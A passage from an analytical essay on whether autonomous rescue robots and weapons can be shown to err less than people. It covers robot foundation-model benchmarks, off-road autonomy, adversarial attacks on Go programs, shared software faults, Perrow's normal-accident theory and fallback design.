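Defenders of these weapons can reply that armies don't demand such proof from people. No army makes a lieutenant complete 30,000 missions without a mistake before giving him a platoon, and the surveys from Iraq suggest that many soldiers would fail such a test. If an error is too rare to measure, demanding proof amounts to a ban, however good the robot is, and bystanders would keep dying from mistakes that a better machine would have avoided. Kalra and Paddock make the same point about cars, where wrongly concluding that a safer car is no safer prolongs the danger from human drivers.

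Wood rejects the comparison with soldiers. He argues that autonomous weapons are weapons, and that the rules for weapons differ from the rules for the people who use them. There is also a practical reason to demand more of the machine. Armies have long experience of how people fail, and one lieutenant's poor judgement affects one platoon, while a software defect is present in every robot that runs the software.

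The defenders' reply works better against a demand for proven superiority than against testing in general, because a state could require only that the robot's error rate be no more than 50% above the human rate. If the true failure rate were one in 1,000 missions for people and half that for the robot, testers would need about 22,000 missions for each instead of 47,000. That standard might be acceptable for a robot that carries ammunition. For one that attacks targets near civilians, the state would be accepting a machine that, as far as the tests had shown, might kill up to 50% more bystanders than soldiers do.

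## What engineering can improve and what resists it

Engineers can improve robots much faster than armies and fire services can improve people, so a robot that fails a safety test this year may pass it in a few years. Most of the recent progress has come from training robots on more varied experience. But robots still fail far more often in situations unlike those they trained on, which are common in collapsed buildings and wars.

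### Learning from every robot's mistakes

When a robot makes a mistake, its developers can add the recording to the training data, retrain the software and send the new version to the whole fleet, whereas when a firefighter makes one, the firefighter and a few colleagues learn from it. A thousand robots working eight hours a day collect 8,000 hours of experience daily, about four years of full-time work for one person. Their software performs as well in the twentieth hour as in the first, though batteries run down and lenses get dirty. Designers can also add sensors that people lack, such as radar.

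Developers used to train a separate program for each robot task. Many now train one large network, called a vision-language-action model, on recordings of many tasks and several kinds of robot. The network usually starts from a model already trained on pictures and text. It receives camera images and an instruction, such as "open the fridge door", and produces motor commands. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of this kind from the company Physical Intelligence. The model has about five billion parameters and plans 50 small movements at a time. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25, and the model then plans again from new images.

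The training data for this model include failed attempts. People scored the recordings for quality from 1 to 5 and marked the mistakes, so the network could learn from a bad attempt without copying it. In use, operators always request a quality of 5 and no mistakes. To test the labels, Ai and colleagues trained versions of the model on the best 30%, 50% and 80% of their laundry-folding data, and on all of it. With labels, performance kept rising as the data grew, even though the average quality fell, whereas the extra data could make the robot worse if the labels were left out. So a fleet can learn from its failures, but somebody has to identify them first, which is hard when a drone sends back no pictures.

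The variety of the robot data mattered more than its quantity. A version trained without the most varied 20% of the data did significantly worse on tasks it had not practised than one trained without a random 20%.

### Unfamiliar tasks and homes

The Physical Intelligence model often succeeded more than 90% of the time on tasks it had practised. It succeeded 60% to 80% of the time on new tasks, or on practised tasks with a robot that had never done them. In one test, it folded shirts with a pair of large industrial arms in 80% of attempts, although it had no recordings of those arms handling laundry. Ten of the company's most experienced remote operators, who had also never folded a shirt with those arms, succeeded in 80.6% of attempts.

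This is a rare comparison of a machine and people on a task new to both, and their results were nearly equal. But the operators had to fold the shirt by controlling the robot, and most of them could presumably have folded it easily by hand. The developers ran the tests themselves, and they concede that they have too much data to be sure which tasks were really new.

Results from homes vary more. In September 2026 the Californian company Figure published tests of its humanoid robot in 30 homes it had never entered. According to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, the robot had to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds, and completed the whole task in 56% of trials. A version not first trained on Figure's recordings of human behaviour did so in 9%. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that the results come from the company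 and have not been independently peer reviewed.

Sunday, another robotics company, claims a 99.1% success rate for folding laundry in homes new to its robot. If that came from one failure in 111 attempts, the true failure rate could still be as high as 4%. News Anyway's *Sunday Robotics Home Robot Folds Clothes in Unfamiliar Houses with 99.1% Success* (2026) reports that the robot's other chores, such as vacuuming and making coffee, do not yet meet the company's own reliability standard. Still, the laundry result suggests that after enough training with different shirts and tables, the software may be able to handle whatever is in an unfamiliar home.

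Results are worse in tests run by people who did not develop the models. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) tested four publicly available models on moving spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one bin to another. The best took about seven times as long per object as a person operating the same robot arm remotely, partly because each outright failure counted as four minutes. The paper also reports that most published tests use 25 trials or fewer per condition, whereas detecting a five-percentage-point difference in success rates by the usual method would take 600 to 1,500 trials.

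*Embodied Interpretability* (2026) reports an average success rate of about 24% for an older Physical Intelligence model on unseen benchmark tasks. On practised tasks, the model's success rate ranged from 100% for taking meat off a grill to 0% for placing cups, so practice doesn't guarantee a low error rate. *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (2026) reports that, in simulation, leading models made many mistakes that conventional evaluations often leave out.

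### Driving off the road

Off-road driving is closer to the conditions that rescue robots and military vehicles face. A vehicle moving at speed has only a partial map, because its sensors can't see behind bushes and collect few measurements of distant ground. In *TravSUITE*, Triest, Shaban and colleagues (2026) trained a network to fill in the gaps. The network learns to take the partial map from one moment of a drive and predict the fuller map that the vehicle built as it drove on. It also learns which ground to cross, and how fast, from about four hours of expert driving.

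The team tested several versions on a full-size all-terrain vehicle over a snowy 1.4 km course. A safety operator took over if a collision seemed imminent or the vehicle stopped making progress. A version that did not fill in the gaps needed four interventions. The best version needed one and had no collisions. The team reports 80% fewer navigation errors in the paper's summary, but going from four interventions to one is a 75% drop. The team seems to have counted a collision twice to get the higher figure. Neither percentage is reliable with so few events. The course was also at the site that supplied most of the training data.

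*Distilling Global Traversability Priors for Image-based Affordance Prediction in Off-road Environments* (2026) reports a larger improvement, from 16 interventions to 2 over five outdoor experiments. Total driving time fell from 504 to 326 seconds. The software uses camera images to judge which edges of the mapped area are worth exploring, which helps the robot avoid dead ends.

Tests of high-speed control can leave out perception. In the trials described in *High-Speed, All-Terrain Autonomy* (2026), a full-size vehicle already had the terrain and obstacles in its map, so the trials measured how well it steered but not how well it recognised hazards. Hardware also matters. In the trials behind *AlphaTruck* (2026), a one-fifth-scale truck drove itself over rough ground at 6 to 10 metres a second, and its reliability also depended on compensating for computing delays, keeping the computer cool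 and making repairs easy.

These results show that off-road robots are improving, but the reported comparisons are between one program and another, so we can't tell from them how close the robots are to human performance.

### How much novelty a robot can afford

A simple model shows when a robot would make fewer errors than a person. Let q be the share of situations that are new to the robot. Suppose the robot errs in 0.5% of familiar situations and 40% of novel ones, and a person errs in 3% and 10% of the same situations. (The person does worse in the novel ones too, because what is new to the robot is often difficult for anyone.) These numbers are illustrative, not measurements. The error rates are

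robot: 0.5% × (1 − q) + 40% × q

person: 3% × (1 − q) + 10% × q

| Share of novel situations | Robot errs | Person errs |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.3% | 3.1% |
| 7.7% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| 20% | 8.4% | 4.4% |

The robot makes fewer errors than the person only when less than about 7.7% of situations are novel. This threshold is F ÷ (F + N), where F is the robot's advantage in familiar situations (2.5 percentage points) and N is the person's advantage in novel ones (30 points). It changes if the error rates of either the robot or the person change.

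| Change | Crossing point |
|---|---|
| None | 7.7% |
| Robot makes no errors in familiar situations | 9.1% |
| Robot's error rate in novel situations falls to 20% | 20% |
| Person is exhausted and errs twice as often in both | 22% |
| Training halves the person's errors in familiar situations | 3.2% |

Eliminating the robot's errors in familiar situations helps very little, because most of its errors come from novel situations, even when only 2% of situations are novel. Halving its errors in those novel situations helps a great deal. The comparison depends just as much on the person's condition, so a robot that makes more errors than a rested rescuer might make fewer than the same rescuer after two nights without sleep.

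More training data can also reduce the share of situations that are new to the robot. If developers made half the novel situations at the 20% site familiar to the robot, its error rate would fall from 8.4% to about 4.45%, almost level with the person's, which would stay at 4.4%.

The 40% figure is plausible, since the Physical Intelligence model failed on 20% to 40% of unseen tasks. The assumed 0.5% for familiar situations is much more generous to the robot than that model's record. If a robot also errs more often than the person in familiar situations, there is no crossing point and the person does better everywhere.

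### Novelty that never runs out

One reason to expect a lasting gap is that each new batch of data covers less new ground than the one before. Common situations appear early, and the remaining ones are rare and extremely varied. Suppose a tenfold increase in data halves the share of novel situations. A robot for which 20% of situations are novel would need about ten times as much data to match the person in the example, and a thousand times as much to reduce the share to 2.5%.

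Developers can estimate the chance that a robot's next situation will be of a new kind, using a method that I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. The chance is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of situations seen. If a robot has logged 10,000 situations and 800 of them were each the only one of their kind, the estimate is 8%. Somebody has to decide what counts as a kind, and the method assumes that the next mission resembles the earlier ones.

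Defenders of robots can reply that novelty only has to fall below the crossing point, not disappear, and that a new situation may be a new combination of familiar parts. Ai and colleagues think their robot may succeed at unseen tasks mainly by "remixing" skills it already has, which they consider a real form of generalisation. But the robot could not load a sweet potato into an air fryer when told only to cook one. It succeeded when a person talked it through the steps, and the developers then used those spoken instructions to train a second program that gave the steps itself.

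This reply works well for kitchens, which change slowly, but less well for wars and disasters, where new weapons and new kinds of damage can appear faster than developers collect examples.

### Opponents who look for the weak spot

An opponent, unlike rubble, can seek out the situations a robot handles worst. In the model, an opponent who could make every situation novel would raise the robot's error rate to 40% and the person's to 10%, however rare such situations were in testing.

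The clearest evidence that very capable software can have such weaknesses comes from the board game Go, in which programs have been beating the best human players since 2016. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength, although it lost to human amateurs.

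Its main trick was to let KataGo surround a group of stones, and then to slowly surround KataGo's ring. KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late to save the stones in the ring. People could learn the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked on the research, won 14 of 15 games against a top program without a computer's help during play.

The failure of later fixes is more worrying than the original defeat. Tseng and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The first added examples of the trick to KataGo's training, the second trained attackers and defenders against each other for nine rounds, and the third used a different type of network. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers still won 91%, 81% and 78% of games against them, respectively. Most of the new attacks were variations on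 the same encirclement.

A Go program should be easy to defend, since the rules never change, both players see the whole board, and the program can practise against itself millions of times. A robot in a war has none of these advantages. But the researchers could play the same frozen program as often as they liked, while an enemy usually can't rehearse against a military robot. Capturing one would make that easier, and Ukrainian intelligence has already taken apart a Russian V2U drone.

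People have weak spots too, and armies have used decoys on them for centuries. How quickly each side adapts may matter most. Suppose an enemy finds a new trick every 60 days, and the robot errs 40% of the time while the trick works and 1% otherwise. If developers take 15 days to fix each trick, the average error rate is about 11%. If they take three days, it is about 3%, which may be better than people manage. But an enemy could also save a trick for a major attack, and the average would then be a poor guide to how the robot performs that day.

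### One fault in a hundred robots

Robots that run the same software can all fail in the same situation, which an average error rate doesn't reveal. Suppose 100 robots each have a 1% chance of error on a mission. Their average error rate is 1% whether they err independently or share a fault that affects either all of them or none.

| | Independent errors | Shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average number that err | 1 | 1 |
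| Chance that none errs | 37% | 99% |
| Chance that ten or more err | About 1 in 13 million | 1% |
| Chance that all 100 err | Practically zero | 1% |

Testing one robot at a time would show the same 1% error rate whether the errors were independent or came from a shared fault. But a commander who needs 90 working robots would almost always have them if the errors were independent, while a shared fault would ruin one mission in 100. If the robots carried weapons, that fault could cause 100 wrong attacks at once.

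A software fault can disable several aircraft at once, even when they have pilots. In February 2007, a group of American F-22 fighters crossed the International Date Line on the way to Japan, and a software fault disabled their navigation and other systems. The pilots followed their tanker aircraft back to Hawaii. Without the tankers, the whole group might have been in serious trouble.

People share faults too, so their errors are not independent. Soldiers learn from the same manuals and follow the same orders, and the Patriot crews of 2003 had all trained mainly against ballistic missiles. Human errors are probably still less uniform than those of robots, because one officer may hesitate where another fires.

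The strongest reply is that when robots run identical software, engineers can correct a fault in all of them within days of finding it, while retraining 100 crews may take months. This benefit depends on someone noticing the fault before it does great harm. A bad update also spreads just as fast. In July 2024, one from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

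### Accidents in complex systems

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however careful their operators are. The parts of these systems interact in ways that designers can't fully foresee, and the systems are tightly coupled, which means that one event leads to the next with little time to intervene. Perrow's main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it, so the operators believed it had closed.

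Perrow argues that adding safety devices doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because each device is another part that can interact with the rest. The Hakuto-R lander, for example, crashed because of a filter that its designers had added for protection.

Paul Scharre applies this argument to autonomous weapons in *Army of None*. He accepts that such a weapon might make fewer errors than a person, but he is concerned about how much damage it could do before anyone regained control. Suppose a soldier makes one wrong attack in every 1,000 and then realises the mistake. A robot malfunctions only once in 10,000 attacks but makes 50 wrong ones before someone stops it. Over 10,000 attacks, the soldier makes 10 wrong ones and the robot about 50, even though the robot goes wrong a tenth as often. (These figures are invented.)

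Scharre also worries about autonomous systems from rival countries reacting to each other. He compares them with the trading programs that contributed to the American stock market's "flash crash" of May 2010, when prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. Exchanges can now halt trading automatically when prices fall suddenly, but nobody can impose a similar halt on two armies.

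Some organisations have run dangerous and complex systems for decades with very few accidents, which suggests that Perrow was too pessimistic. The US Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963. It then introduced SUBSAFE, a strict inspection and certification programme, and has not lost a certified submarine since. Scharre points out, however, that the Navy relies on experienced crews who can respond to surprises, and that it can practise its normal work every day. An army, by contrast, can't practise a real war against an enemy who is trying to deceive its robots.

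Perrow's argument applies to some robots much more than others. A single search robot in a cave moves slowly, and its operators can usually pause it. Hundreds of armed drones that share data and react within seconds have both properties he warned about.

### Narrower missions

Designers can reduce the share of novel situations a robot encounters by limiting where it works and what it does. In the model, the robot makes more errors than people at a site where 20% of situations are novel, but fewer if its operators use it only where 2% are.

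A narrow task is also easier for people to check. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, Major General Luke Cropsey says operators using AI for restricted purposes still have a fairly good idea of what the results should look like. Ryan Tseng of Shield AI, which makes military autonomy software, recommends keeping complex AI separate from an aircraft's flight controls and other critical systems. A bad plan from the AI might then ruin a mission without crashing the aircraft.

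Limiting a robot's ammunition or operating time also narrows its mission. If the robot in Scharre's case had to stop for a check after five attacks, its wrong attacks would fall from 50 to five, half the soldier's number. But with any such limit, people still have to do the work that falls outside it, including work in many of the situations that make robots attractive.

### Recognising the unfamiliar and asking for help

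A robot can do better across a wider range of missions if it can detect when a situation is beyond its abilities. Triest and colleagues built a form of this into their off-road vehicle. Their network predicts a range of possible penalties for crossing each patch of ground, and the range is wide when the network is uncertain. The planner can use the average of the worst part of the range instead of the overall average, which raises the penalty for uncertain ground. The software becomes more cautious when the vehicle is moving fast and less cautious when the vehicle is making little progress.

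The snowy course included traffic cones, which had not appeared in training. The ordinary version planned a path straight through them. The cautious version gave them a high enough penalty to go around, though its average speed was 6% lower. It only had to detect that its own prediction was unreliable, not identify the cones. This won't work on every unfamiliar object, because recognition software can assign high confidence to a wrong answer.

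The novelty model can be used to estimate how much such a warning helps. Suppose the robot recognises 75% of novel situations and hands them to a person, but also hands over 5% of familiar ones by mistake. At a site with 20% novelty, the combined error rate is 4.0%, compared with 8.4% for the robot alone and 4.4% for the person alone. The robot hands over only 19% of situations, so the person has much less to do. With only 2% novelty, it hands over about 6%, more than three-quarters of them by mistake.

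When a robot asks for help, an early false alarm forces a reset and another attempt, while a correct alarm may come too late to be useful. *RESCUE* (2026) proposes judging alarms by whether acting on them would help. The method returns a simulated robot to an earlier moment, tries different interventions from there and estimates how long each could still save the task. Many robots have no alarm. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025), a review, found that most such systems at the time had no way to detect their own failures or respond to them.

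Who answers the request also matters. Genua, Boguslavskii and Li (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation*, simulated a robot with one helper beside it and another at a remote screen. The pair solved 78% of problems in time when the software assigned them at random, and 95% when it learned what each helper was good at and assigned them on that basis. The helper beside the robot solved every problem in time under both methods. The remote helper's success rate rose from 55% to 82%, and judging from the combined rates, this helper also received a smaller share of the problems.

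That is encouraging for a hospital, but hostile environments usually have nobody beside the robot. The remote person would have to handle every problem, including those that need hands on site, such as moving a cable or lifting something too large for the robot's gripper. Jamming or thick concrete can also cut the robot off from remote help. Home robots face fewer of these obstacles. The company 1X plans to let owners book a remote expert for tasks that its NEO robot can't yet do alone, according to Market Business News.

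Shared faults can also overwhelm the people who help the robots. If 100 robots each need two minutes of help an hour, five people can easily cope. If all the robots request help at once, the last one gets its answer after 40 minutes. Waymo had this kind of problem in December 2025, when a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Its taxis could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes requested confirmation from remote staff. The company said the surge in requests caused delays, and stationary taxis added to the congestion.

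### Mixing designs

An army or rescue service could reduce the risk of losing all its robots to a shared fault by buying several designs. If each design has an independent 1% chance of a fault that disables every copy, dividing 100 robots equally among four designs instead of using a single design lowers the chance of losing all 100 from 1% to one in 100 million. It also raises the chance of losing at least 25 from 1% to about 4%.

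Real robot designs are not fully independent of each other, and neither are separately written programs. Robot developers often use the same public data, pretrained models and computer chips. The trick that defeated the Go program KataGo also worked against some programs from other teams. Using different kinds of sensors probably helps more than buying similar camera-based software from two companies, but it also requires more spare parts and training, and gives people less experience with each design.

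### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping is the most common fallback, and it works far better for a rover on Mars than for an aircraft in flight or a truck under attack. A robot carrying an injured person away from a fire might also do more harm by waiting for help than by following an uncertain path.

A fallback also depends on the robot identifying its situation correctly. In October 2023 a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about six metres. Pulling over is a sensible response to most collisions, but here the car should have stayed where it was. Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles because they shared the fault.

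Opponents can exploit a robot that is designed to stop when it is unsure. Activists in San Francisco discovered in 2023 that they could immobilise a driverless taxi by putting a traffic cone on its bonnet. An enemy who finds a similar trick against a supply robot could halt a convoy without firing, then attack it while it is stationary. If the designers respond by making the robot stop less readily, it will be more likely to hit real obstacles, including people.

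Designers can instead plan for the harm a failure would do. *Failing Gracefully* (Nguyen, Ghani and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding a penalty to each movement a robot considers. The penalty is the chance that a failure at that moment would hurt someone or damage something, multiplied by how serious the harm would be. For example, a robot carrying hot water would hold the bottle on the side away from a person.

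Suppose one route takes 10 units of effort and a longer one takes 14. A breakdown would injure someone 20% of the time on the short route and 2% of the time on the long one, and an injury counts as 100 units. Adding the effort to the expected harm from a breakdown gives 30 for the short route and 16 for the long one, so the robot should take the long one. The method is designed for homes, but a rescue robot could use the same reasoning to avoid a corridor where a breakdown would trap people behind it.

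If an armed robot loses contact with its commanders, the obvious fallback is to hold fire. That may be sensible when the robot patrols alone, but it can endanger soldiers when the robot is guarding a platoon. Commanders would therefore have to choose the fallback before the mission.
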